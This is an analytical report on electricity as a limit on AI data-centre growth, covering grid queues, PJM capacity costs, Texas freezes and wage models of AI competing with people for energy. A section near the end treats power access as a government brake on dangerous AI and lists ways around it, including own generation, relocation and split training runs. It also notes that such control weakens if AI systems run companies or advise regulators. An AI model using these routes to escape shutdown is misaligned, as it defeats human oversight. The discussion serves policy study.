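Delays are more common among ordinary projects. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation because of a shortage of power hardware. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped making new connections for data centres because its grid can't take the load. Despite these delays, US spending on data-centre construction in early 2026 was nearly four times as high as a year earlier.

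*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the agency's April report, gives waiting times of about five years for gas turbines, two to three years for transformers and one to two years for high-end memory. NYU DRI puts the wait for transformers at four to five years, compared with two to two and a half years before the AI boom. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Manufacturers could shorten the waits by building more factories, but most are only expanding the ones they have because they fear the boom won't last.

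Plans for new data centres are a poor measure of the electricity shortage. The capacity that developers propose in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that those grids can support, and the IEA says that not all of it will be built. Rejecting a project that nobody would have finished does not slow AI growth. Developers also tend to request larger connections than they need at first.

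Even so, connecting data centers to the grid is a problem. In 2025, PJM, which runs the largest US grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet expected demand. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the debate over which power source to build distracts from the harder problem of delivering power where customers need it.

The shortage is mostly local because data centres cluster in a few places. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives an IEA forecast that world electricity demand will rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030. Data centres would add about 100 TWh a year, less than a tenth of the increase.

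### What a developer could pay

Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The cost of running an AI chip supports their claim, at least for a single company.

An H100 and its share of the other equipment draw up to 1.7 kilowatts. Running at full power all year, they use about 14,900 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A reader commenting on *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* put the typical price for industry in Texas at $0.10 per kWh. At that price, the electricity costs about $1,490 a year, or $7,450 over five years.

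The chip and the building cost much more. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it at up to $50 billion, according to The Information, a technology news site. Multiplying the cost per kilowatt by 1.7 gives the investment for each H100.

| | Site at $30 billion per GW | Site at $50 billion per GW |
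|---|---|---|
| Investment per H100 | $51,000 | $85,000 |
| Electricity over five years | $7,450 | $7,450 |
| Electricity's share of the total | 13% | 8% |
| Price of electricity that would raise the total by a quarter | $0.30 per kWh | $0.41 per kWh |

A developer that could bear a 25% rise in total cost could therefore pay three to four times the Texas price for electricity. Buildings last longer than chips, so spreading their cost over more years would make electricity's share of the total somewhat larger.

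Waiting is also expensive. At $20 billion per gigawatt, the chips cost $34,000 per H100, or $6,800 per year over a five-year life. Leaving an H100 idle for a year wastes almost as much money as its electricity costs over five years. A company that already has the chips could pay about 90% more for electricity over the following five years to start a year earlier, and still break even.

This argument works less well for the whole industry. One company can move up the queue by offering more for a turbine, but another company then waits longer. If every developer offers more, prices rise, but the supply of turbines does not grow until factories expand. Spending can increase the total power supply over a longer period. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that a developer could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years if it paid for them.

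### Ways around the grid

Many American developers plan to generate their own power. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, puts planned gas plants linked to US data centres at about 180 GW, almost as much as the European Union's total gas capacity. Developers plan 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world.

Few of these plants will be ready soon. *The IEA Weighs in* counts 70 GW of proposed plants at data-centre sites, with 5.6 GW under construction. The IEA expects on-site gas to provide 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

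A site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because it must keep running when a turbine fails or needs maintenance and can't import power from its neighbours as a grid can. AI also makes demand unusually variable, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. Demand can swing by more than half of a site's rated power within a second, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* warns that this can strain on-site equipment. Batteries help smooth the swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

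The extra capacity is affordable. Asterisk cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant that could run a one-gigawatt site. Adding 30% to 70% more capacity raises that to between $4.6 billion and $6 billion, or 15% to 20% of the cost of a $30 billion site. But it also requires more turbines, which are already scarce, so on-site gas isn't necessarily faster than waiting for the grid.

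Solar power with batteries avoids the queue for turbines but needs a lot of land. In a sunny place, panels average about a fifth of their rated power, so a steady gigawatt takes about 5 GW of panels. At 200 watts per square metre, the panels alone would cover 25 square kilometres. The reader who gave the Texas price suggests buying a few square kilometres of desert and using cheap grid power at night, but that much land would supply only a small part of the power a gigawatt site needs. A site without grid power would need batteries to last through the night, and more batteries or a gas plant for cloudy days.

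Companies can also spread one training run over several sites, each with its own power supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would process part of a batch of training data and calculate changes to the model's weights. The sites would then combine these changes and update the weights before starting the next batch. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, but Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading a run leaves its total power demand about the same, so it helps only if shortages are local.

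Another option is to use the spare capacity of existing grids. Utilities build enough to meet demand on the hottest or coldest days, so much of their equipment is idle for most of the year. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take 76 GW of new load if the owners of that load gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could otherwise use in a year, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours. That is more than the 50 GW of US AI capacity that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for 2030. The researchers compared new load with past peaks in demand and didn't check whether local lines could carry the power.

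Operators could cover such brief cuts in grid power with batteries or generators, or by pausing training, but few have a reason to offer this. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that markets pay power producers to cut output when there is too much electricity, but no similar system rewards large customers for using less when there is too little. Utilities therefore plan as if every data centre will draw its full load when the grid is most strained, which makes connections slower and more expensive.

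### Memory chips and money

Sources disagree about whether power, chips or finance is the main limit on AI growth. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* states as a premise that electricity is the most binding constraint on American computing. The Information, reporting on a panel it held with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, says that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. These companies must raise large sums to buy the AI chips they rent out, so a shortage of capital would affect them early.

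Memory chips are at least as plausible a limit on AI growth as power. AI chips of the usual design need high-bandwidth memory, which is also scarce. A developer that can't get a grid connection can sometimes bring in gas turbines, but it has no comparable way to make memory. However, the wait for memory is shorter than the wait for turbines, so power may remain scarce for longer.

Finance has so far kept up. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* had projected cumulative spending of $2.35 trillion by 2030 in its most aggressive scenario for generative AI. The IEA now expects another $4 trillion of investment by 2030, although that includes ordinary data centres and energy equipment.

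Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they will have to borrow more or draw on savings, so growth will depend on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn. Investors have already become wary of some smaller companies. A fund that holds shares in specialist AI cloud providers lost over 43% of its value in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable.

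Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, whose plans cost far more than its profits could cover, and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading companies. That could change quickly if AI earned less than investors hope, and data-centre construction would then slow even if power were available.

### China's power and its chips

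China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of China's total, and they produce less energy per gigawatt than coal, gas or nuclear plants, so the gap in energy is smaller than the gap in capacity.

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity use in 2026 will grow by 5.5% in China and by nearly 2% in the United States. China generates about a third of the world's electricity, so 5.5% is roughly 580 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. For the United States, 2% is about 85 TWh.

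Chips appear to limit China's AI more than electricity does. If electricity were the main limit, China should be well ahead in computing, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The site runs on Huawei's own chips because US export rules restrict sales of the best American ones to China. This comparison covers only one Chinese site, which can't represent the whole country.

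American developers also depend on China for power equipment. NYU DRI notes that China is the largest producer of the transformers and other gear that connect data centres to the grid. A trade dispute could therefore slow construction in the United States even if the country had enough power plants.

### Evidence that would single out power

The clearest evidence that power is the limit would be finished chips in storage because their owner has nowhere to plug them in. If chips were the limit, there would be finished buildings with live grid connections and empty racks. A data centre's delay alone doesn't show that power is the limit, because the project may also be waiting for memory chips or a loan.

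Microsoft comes closest to the first case. It has an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders it can't fill because of power constraints, according to Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*. But Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and gains if people believe power is scarce. The backlog figure also doesn't show how many chips Microsoft had ready for those orders.

Prices could help to separate the causes. If power is the scarcer input, chips should become cheaper and easier to get, while developers pay increasing prices for sites with a working connection and scrap old chips early to free power for more efficient ones. Memory was also scarce in 2026, so prices that year could not show that power alone was the constraint. The test will be easier to apply if the memory shortage ends after 2027, as the IEA expects, because the wait for a new gas turbine already extends beyond 2030.

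Comparing a company's sites is another way to test whether power limits growth, since the company can buy the same chips and borrow at the same rate wherever it builds. If its sites grow quickly where power is available and stall where it isn't, power is the likely cause. Researchers would have to allow for other local differences, such as planning rules and the bans on new data centres that some communities want. They would also need to know when each site got its power connection and when its chips arrived, but companies rarely publish either date.

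## Evidence from bills, grids and politics

When a data centre connects to a crowded grid, other customers may pay more for electricity or wait longer for their own connections. On a grid with spare capacity, they may pay less. Researchers have found signs of both effects in the United States. Their studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they measure different things.

### How a data centre changes other people's bills

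Much of an electricity bill pays for lines, substations and other equipment whose cost doesn't depend on how much power people use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh. It must then charge an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and needs no new equipment, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If it needs new lines that cost $300 million a year, and the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. If the lines cost $200 million a year, the charge stays at 10 cents, because they add 10 cents of cost for each kilowatt-hour the data centre buys.

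A shortage of power plants can raise bills much faster. PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses auctions to set what it pays power plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. All the plants in an area receive the same price, so extra demand raises the cost of existing capacity as well as new capacity. Suppose PJM buys 100 GW at $100 per megawatt per day, or $3.65 billion a year. If 2 GW of new demand pushes the price to $150, the total rises to $5.58 billion. A 2% increase in demand has then raised the cost by 53%, and existing customers pay nearly all of the increase.

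The IEA concludes that data centres "do not necessarily raise electricity prices". Where supply is plentiful, steady demand can lower prices by using power plants and lines more fully. Where supply is tight, growing demand requires new investment. Data centres make that investment hard to plan, because companies build them quickly and often request more power than they need at first.

### Why the studies disagree

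The most reassuring evidence comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues studied what drove price changes in each state. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's results for 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose where it shrank. The link held up well when the researchers accounted for other influences on prices.

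Cause and effect may partly run the other way, since cheap electricity attracts factories and data centres. An average price can also fall without helping households. If households pay 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and a new data centre pays 8, the state's average drops even though every household pays the same as before.

A working paper from Georgia Tech looked at counties instead of states and found that electricity rates rose slightly, on average, after a county's first data centre arrived. The consultancy E3 describes the paper in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) and cautions that it covers only some US counties. E3 also notes that the Berkeley laboratory's results were different in the PJM region.

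PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculates each capacity auction as if there were no data centres and compares that with the actual result. It estimates that data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions, BTW Media reports.

These findings can all be right. The Berkeley data end in 2024, when PJM still had plenty of spare capacity, and the first of the expensive auctions set prices for the year starting in June 2025. Comparing states would also miss much of the auctions' effect. If data centres in Virginia raise the capacity price throughout PJM, customers in a PJM state with no data centres pay the higher price too.

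The monitor's method, by contrast, isolates the cost of scarce power plants but leaves out any saving from spreading the cost of lines over more sales. It also holds the set of power plants fixed, although owners might have closed some of them without data centres. It gives a good estimate of what the auctions would have cost with the same plants and less demand, but it doesn't show how much each household's bill rose. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, which protect their customers from auction prices.

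The Berkeley laboratory's researchers don't claim that their result always holds. In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) told an audience that the effect of data centres on prices "could go either way".

### PJM: paying for data centres before they exist

PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It forecasts that peak summer demand will rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Capacity auctions take place in advance, so customers began paying for much of this growth before it happened.

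The prices, total costs and reserves below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Reserves are the capacity that PJM secured beyond expected peak demand.

| Year of supply, from June | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Cost attributed to data centres | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not estimated | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | 18.5% |
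| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | 14.7% |

The data-centre figure for 2025/26 comes from S&P Global (2026), and the 2026/27 figure is the monitor's four-auction total minus the figures for the other three. Data centres weren't the only reason for the first price jump. For 2025/26, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants and brought the area of Dominion, a Virginia utility, into the auction.

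The fall in the share attributed to data centres doesn't mean their effect on the grid has shrunk. PJM agreed on a price cap with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and the last two auctions reached it. Once the price is at the cap, further demand produces a shortage instead of a higher price. PJM wants reserves of 20%, enough that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. In the latest auction it secured 6,831 MW less than that standard requires. PJM says this doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but it will have to run the grid with smaller reserves and more risk.

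The latest auction brought in only 525 MW of new and expanded generation, while the capacity PJM needed rose by about 3,600 MW. High prices should attract more new power plants than this, and New Jersey's investigators blame the weak response on obstacles outside the market, doubts about how many data centres companies will build, and PJM's own plans to change the rules. PJM adds that the price cap can discourage investment. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the previous year's shortfall to the surge in data-centre demand combined with supply-chain problems.

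Most of the money pays for capacity to serve data centres that companies haven't built yet. According to Utility Dive, the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 to future sites. If the companies cancel those sites, customers will have paid for reserves that nobody needed. But PJM would be even shorter of power if it ignored the forecasts and the sites opened.

PJM first tried to solve this by separating new data centres from everyone else. Under its proposal for "non-capacity-backed load", PJM wouldn't have bought reserves for new large customers that lacked their own supply, and those customers would have lost power first in a shortage. Utility Dive reports that PJM dropped the proposal after wide opposition. PJM's staff also suggested that large customers put up money as security for the capacity they plan to buy.

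The monitor wants new data centres to bring their own generation or get it through separate 15-year contracts. Either option would protect other customers only if the generation is new, because a data centre that signs a contract with an existing power plant takes that plant's output away from the rest of the grid.

In July 2026, PJM was still working on rules for connecting large customers and for buying emergency supplies. Its existing rules require a "backstop" auction if reserves fall short of the target by more than one percentage point in three auctions in a row. Reserves have now fallen that far short in two in a row.

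### Texas: a queue, an audit and two freezes

Texas has its own grid, which serves most of the state and is run by an operator called ERCOT. In 2025 the state passed Senate Bill 6 to set rules for very large electricity users. Kern (2026) explains in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that companies asking for a connection must prove they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

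Despite the law, large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW by August 2026, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests were for data centres. Drawing 474 GW all year would use about 4,150 TWh, close to annual US electricity use. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, has said that much of this demand will never arrive.

Governor Greg Abbott then issued two orders that stopped projects in different ways.

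| Date of order | What it stopped | Where it applied | Position on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | New data-centre connections, until ERCOT finished an audit | ERCOT's grid | Audit due on 10 December |
| 21 September 2026 | State environmental permits for data-centre projects, until the same audit was finished | The whole state, including sites with no grid connection | Normal reviews had resumed on 16 November |

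Lawyers disagreed about the reach of the August order. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reads it as covering every data centre in ERCOT's queue, whatever its size. Mondaq's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks For Data Center Developers* (2026) reports that ERCOT stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on, so the order may not have applied to smaller sites. It didn't cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and it probably didn't affect sites that generated all their own power. ERCOT also postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of how much power it could give a group of large projects, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026).

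The September order closed the gap for off-grid sites, because a gas plant needs an air permit from the state environmental agency even if it never connects to the grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) notes that the order could also stop separate companies that build power plants for data centres. The pause may not have been complete at first. Kern cites a report by the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen that the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three such gas projects within days of the order. Abbott's press secretary said the state had approved no permits.

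The agency went back to normal reviews on 16 November, before the audit was finished. It said ERCOT had completed the audit, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But on 3 December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that the audit would be completed on 10 December and presented to the utility commission on 17 December. The difference may be because, by Kern's account, ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities but had not finished its reports. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its base in Texas.

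The August pause on grid connections therefore still applied, by its own terms, on 3 December. A stricter one may soon replace it. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office on 19 January 2027. State lawmakers have also filed several bills to restrict data centres.

### Ireland and the local bans

Data centres already use so much of Ireland's electricity that a few new ones can affect the whole country's supply. Ireland's energy regulator has written a connection policy specifically for them, which requires a new data centre to provide both new renewable generation and new dispatchable generation (plants that operators can turn on when needed). A developer that can't find a gas turbine or a battery has to wait, and other customers don't have to share existing plants with it. The policy settles in advance who must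 wait when supply is short, which PJM is still debating.

Some American governments have stopped accepting new data centre projects. The board of Loudoun County in Virginia, home to one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, Jacobs contrasts New York's statewide moratorium with the narrower pause in Texas.

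A county's ban protects its residents from noise and construction much better than from higher bills. A project that moves from Loudoun to another county in PJM still adds to the same regional demand, so Loudoun's residents could pay the higher capacity price without receiving the site's tax revenue.

Bans and pauses also invite lawsuits, especially when the rules are vague. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* says that Abbott's August order listed the information companies had to supply but not what would count as passing. The commentary calls this a due-process problem because two similar projects could get opposite answers without either developer knowing why. It also argues that serious developers may benefit from the audit, because it could remove speculative projects ahead of them in the queue.

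### Who has prevailed

No grid operator in these places cut off homes to keep data centres running, though households in PJM have helped pay for the data centres' power. Most of those who went without power were developers still waiting to connect, because grid operators generally protect existing customers.

Who pays depends on each region's rules. PJM includes expected data centres in its demand forecast and charges customers across the region for the capacity needed to meet it, so households share the cost by default. The $6.3 billion for 2028/29 comes to about $94 for each of PJM's 67 million residents, although data centres and other businesses will pay part of that, and utilities with their own plants will pay less. Texas and Ireland require developers to bear more of the cost before they can connect.

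Curtailment rules decide who loses power in an emergency. Texas requires new large customers to accept cuts, while PJM dropped its plan to cut their power first. Voluntary cuts have more support, because grids could take far more data centres if those sites gave up power for a few hours a year. CSIS, like the IEA, wants utilities to reward such sites with better connections, but only if they commit to a binding plan for the cuts. Utilities can't yet rely on these promises, because they have no agreed way to check that a site will keep them. Google, Oracle and several utilities are testing the idea in an EPRI project. The proposal's author also advises data-centre developers and Emerald AI, a company taking part in that project, so she has an interest in its success.

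None of these outcomes is permanent. Abbott had welcomed data centres to Texas before he froze their connections, and companies can lobby officials just as voters can. So far, though, elected officials have been willing to delay very valuable projects when enough residents objected.

### Power access as a brake on dangerous AI

Some writers on AI safety want governments to use the same powers against AI systems that seem likely to cause a catastrophe, by refusing or cutting off electricity to the sites that train or run them. The proposal relies on large data centres being hard to hide or move. A model can be copied in minutes and chips can be smuggled, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, permits and usually a grid connection, all of which take time and involve public authorities.

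Proponents would first require a company asking for a very large grid connection to say whether it planned to train leading AI models at the site, who its main customers were and how it would shut the site down. Independent auditors would check the answers, and a company that refused would get less power or get it later. Once connected, the operator would have to report major changes, such as new chips or a new kind of customer.

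Governments already do parts of this for other reasons. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a special category for cryptocurrency mining and can impose different charges on customers who request power for another purpose and then use it for mining. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year. Singapore allocates new data-centre capacity through a competition with environmental conditions.

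Evidence from Texas suggests that control over power can force companies to disclose information. Before the freeze, the utility commission asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and 28 replied. Once grid connections depended on the answers, 95% of the projects in the audit responded. The two surveys differed in other ways, but the threat of losing power probably explains much of the change. Disclosure to the public remained voluntary, and by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to it. The questions in the August order covered finance, ownership, power, water and effects on neighbours, but not which AI models a site would train or how dangerous they might be.

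Critics of the proposal raise several problems:

- **On-site generation.** A site with its own gas plant doesn't need the grid. The September order in Texas shows that a state can still reach such a site through its air permit, at least before the plant is running. Afterwards, someone would have to order the operator to shut down and make sure that it did.
- **Relocation.** A developer can move to another state or country. The more places adopt the same rule, the harder this becomes, but American voters' complaints about bills don't give a foreign government any reason to join. Export controls on chips may do more to limit what a company can build abroad.
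- **Efficiency.** A limit on power is only a loose limit on capability, because better chips and algorithms could raise effective compute roughly fourfold a year on the same supply.
- **Poor targeting.** Electricity use doesn't show what a computer is doing. The pauses in Texas treated a site for email the same as one for training the most advanced AI.

Poor targeting is probably the most serious of these. If training Grok 4 took three months, the energy figure Ritchie cites implies an average draw of about 140 MW. Many sites are that large, and a developer could split the work among smaller ones. Rationing power strictly enough to stop every such run would also stop a lot of harmless computing. Running a copy of a trained model takes far less power than training it, so people could run copies in places the rule doesn't cover.

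The flexible connections that CSIS proposes would let a site meet its promise to cut grid demand by using batteries or generators instead of switching off computers. That is sensible for a grid operator, which only needs the demand on the grid to fall, but a site could pass every curtailment test and still run a dangerous model on its own power. An emergency shutdown rule would need a separate test that the chips stop. It would also need a list of other services in the same building, such as hospital systems, that people couldn't safely switch off.

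Control over electricity could help governments find large AI sites and slow their construction. It would work best where officials already know which sites matter, and it couldn't replace other safeguards, such as rules about chips or AI models.

These disputes are all between companies, officials and voters, so the bills in PJM and the freeze in Texas can't show whether an AI system would try to take electricity from people. But an AI system that wanted a gigawatt today would need people to buy the turbines, sign the contracts and issue the permits, and a governor could hold up the project with a letter. That protection depends on officials being willing to refuse and operators obeying them. It would be weaker if AI systems came to run the companies and advise the regulators, or if governments relied so heavily on AI for taxes and defence that they no longer dared to switch it off.

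## Economic models of people outbid for energy

Officials have so far protected households by making data centres wait. A market alone would not protect them, because energy companies can sell to whoever pays most. If AI companies began to outbid households, people's access to energy would depend on their income and wealth.

### Comparative advantage when compute is scarce

The economist Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. He bases this on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than others. The opportunity cost of a task is the value of the best thing one could have done instead.

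In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. To complete the example, suppose that the same person would produce only $50 an hour as an engineer.

| | Value of an hour of medicine | Value of an hour of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Person | $200 | $50 |

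In this example, a unit of compute is five times as good as a person at medicine and 40 times as good at engineering. Ten units of compute doing engineering and ten people practising medicine produce $22,000 an hour. Moving one unit of compute to medicine adds $1,000 but loses $2,000 from engineering, so the total falls to $21,000. The AI's owner does better by leaving medicine to people, who can earn up to $200 an hour.

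The example works because compute is limited. Smith argues that it would hold for any amount of compute, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI and would also pay people more. If GDP per person reached $10 million, he writes, rich people wouldn't hesitate to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

### When people and machines need the same energy

A shortage of chips restrains AI without hurting people, because people don't use compute. But they do need energy, and Smith sees this as the main danger to his argument. He compares it with what happened to horses, which kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived but needed urban land for stables and people's time to look after them. Their owners could use both more profitably for something else, so the number of horses collapsed.

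Adding energy to the example shows how the same could happen to people. Suppose that an hour of the AI's work takes 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and that energy is the only thing limiting the amount of compute. The AI's owner would pay up to $400 per kWh for another hour of engineering worth $2,000. The doctor's $200 would buy half a kilowatt-hour, enough for about 12 minutes at the world's average energy use of 2,400 watts per person. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but couldn't afford to live on it. (In practice, the value of engineering would fall as AI did more of it, so the price of energy would stop rising before it reached $400.)

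Smith gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen. Governments would probably limit AI's energy use before people starved. Energy is also only one of the costs of compute. He cites Rock's Law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices, by contrast, have changed little.

Electricity is a small share of the cost of running AI chips, which supports the second reason but also means that AI companies can pay several times the normal price for power and outbid households. Scarce chips limit how much electricity these companies want, but not how much they would pay for each unit. Households are therefore fairly safe while suppliers can keep adding power stations, but much less safe in a sudden shortage.

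Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* lists electricity among the things that will keep compute scarce and so keep people employed. This gets Smith's distinction wrong, because a shortage of electricity limits AI but also makes it compete with people for something they need.

Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026 with a new preface. He now says the economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy, rather than all the jobs. He favours laws that limit data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

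### Work that doesn't pay for food

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but the gain can be tiny. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage, even one that doesn't pay for food. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there would be or who would receive the gains.

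Barnett considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. He uses a standard model of production:

**Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1**

Y is output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, which includes AI as well as people, and K is capital such as factories and roads. W is land or any other resource that investment can't increase. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a × Y ÷ L. If labour and capital both grow by a factor n while W stays fixed, then:

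**change in wage = change in A × n^(-c)**

The exponent c is the share of income that goes to the owners of land and other fixed resources. If AI expands labour and capital a thousandfold and technology does not improve, wages fall by half if c is 0.1 and to about an eighth of their original level if c is 0.3. A 20-fold fall in wages would take about 20,000 times as much labour and capital if c is 0.3, and ten trillion times as much if c is 0.1. This form of the model keeps c constant. If land and energy are harder to replace than it assumes, their share of income will rise as they become scarce, and wages will fall faster.

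Wages could fall much sooner if AI multiplied faster than factories and roads. With a = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut wages to about a sixteenth of their original level. Barnett thinks it is plausible that physical capital would lag behind AI in this way, because the world's compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be a huge project. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, so he expects wages may hold up or rise for many years.

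He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, fixed resources pull wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could fall only so far, because workers who couldn't afford food died and labour became scarcer. AI removes that limit if it can do the same work on less energy than a person needs. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same argument, saying it would then make more sense to use the resources that sustain people to produce more AI labour.

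Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are his personal guesses rather than results from the model. They cover only wages, and he expects most people to live well on other income.

### A wage set by the price of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what wages would be once machines could do every job. It separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In the model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people may do it alongside them.

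The two-task example shows how this affects wages. If compute became so plentiful that another hour of engineering was worth only $1,000, some of the AI would move into medicine. AI does five times as much medicine in an hour as a person, so the human doctor could earn at most a fifth of what an hour of compute earned. Restrepo finds the same for any job that both people and machines do:

**wage per hour = compute needed for an hour of the work × price of compute**

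People who do supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this. If they earned more, it would be worth using compute instead.

Erdil and Besiroglu provide inputs for calculating such a wage. They assume that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and that a dollar buys 2 × 10^18 FLOP. An hour of work then takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP and costs $1.80. However, their compute price includes $30,000 for three years of energy for one H100. A 700-watt chip uses about 18,400 kWh in that time, which implies an electricity price of $1.63 per kWh.

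More realistic costs change the result and make it possible to separate energy from everything else. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. If it averages 40% of that, matching one brain takes 2.5 chips. At $51,000 per chip for the hardware and its share of the site, spread over five years, they cost $2.91 an hour. They also use 4.25 kWh of electricity. (Erdil and Besiroglu assume the same 40%, but of a peak four times as high for 8-bit arithmetic, which would cut both figures to a quarter.)

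| Case | Wage per hour | Energy that an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at $0.10 per kWh | $3.34 | 33 kWh |
| Electricity at $1 per kWh | $7.16 | 7.2 kWh |
| Electricity at $10 per kWh | $45 | 4.5 kWh |
| AI needs a tenth of the compute, electricity at $0.10 | $0.33 | 3.3 kWh |
| AI needs a tenth of the compute, electricity at $10 | $4.54 | 0.45 kWh |

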